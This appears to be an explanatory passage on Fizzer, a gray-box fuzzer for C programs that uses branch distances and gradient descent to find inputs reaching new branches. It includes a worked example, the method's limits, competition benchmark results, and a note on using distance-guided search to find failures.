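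*Gray-Box Fuzzing via Gradient Descent and Boolean Expression Coverage* (Jonáš, Strejček and colleagues, 2024) presents Fizzer, a tool that uses this distance. Fizzer adds code to the program to record the distance at every comparison, including those whose results the program stores and uses later. To reach a new branch, it flips the input's bits one at a time to find which bytes affect the distance. It then changes the values that contain those bytes one by one to estimate the slopes, and moves towards a distance of zero.

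Suppose a branch requires $3x + y = 100$ and the current input is $(10, 10)$. The distance has size 60, which falls by 3 when $x$ rises by 1 and by 1 when $y$ does. Fizzer chooses the step length at which a linear prediction of the distance reaches zero. Here that length is $60/(3^2 + 1^2) = 6$, so $x$ rises by 18 and $y$ by 6. This one step gives $(28, 16)$, which satisfies the condition. When the prediction is poor, Fizzer also tries steps up to 1,000 times longer or shorter. If none of them helps, it holds the inputs with the steepest slopes fixed and varies the others.

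The sample space is simple here, because a program that reads integers has to handle any integers it receives. The difficult constraint is that the input must still reach the comparison. Fizzer gives an infinite distance to any input that takes a different path before the comparison, so it rejects such inputs instead of projecting them back. When a condition is not a comparison, the distance is either 1 or 0, so Fizzer has no gradient to follow. A comparison with a scrambled value, such as a checksum, does give a distance, but that distance changes unpredictably with the input.

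Jonáš and colleagues tested Fizzer on 2,933 C programs from a 2023 software-testing competition, with 15 minutes of processor time for each. Its inputs covered 57.3% of branches on average. The competition's winner, FuSeBMC, which combines fuzzing with symbolic analysis of the code, covered 61.0%, and the other two tools in the comparison covered 56.2% and 54.3%. Fizzer did better than all three on 145 programs. These results don't show how much the gradient helped, because Fizzer also finds new branches while flipping bits and by copying bytes from earlier inputs.

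A search for inputs that reach a branch can also find failures if the tester adds a check whose branch runs only when the program fails. For example, if a controller should never request a speed above 30, the tester can add the check `if (speed > 30)`, and the distance $30 - \text{speed}$ shows how close each input came to causing a failure.
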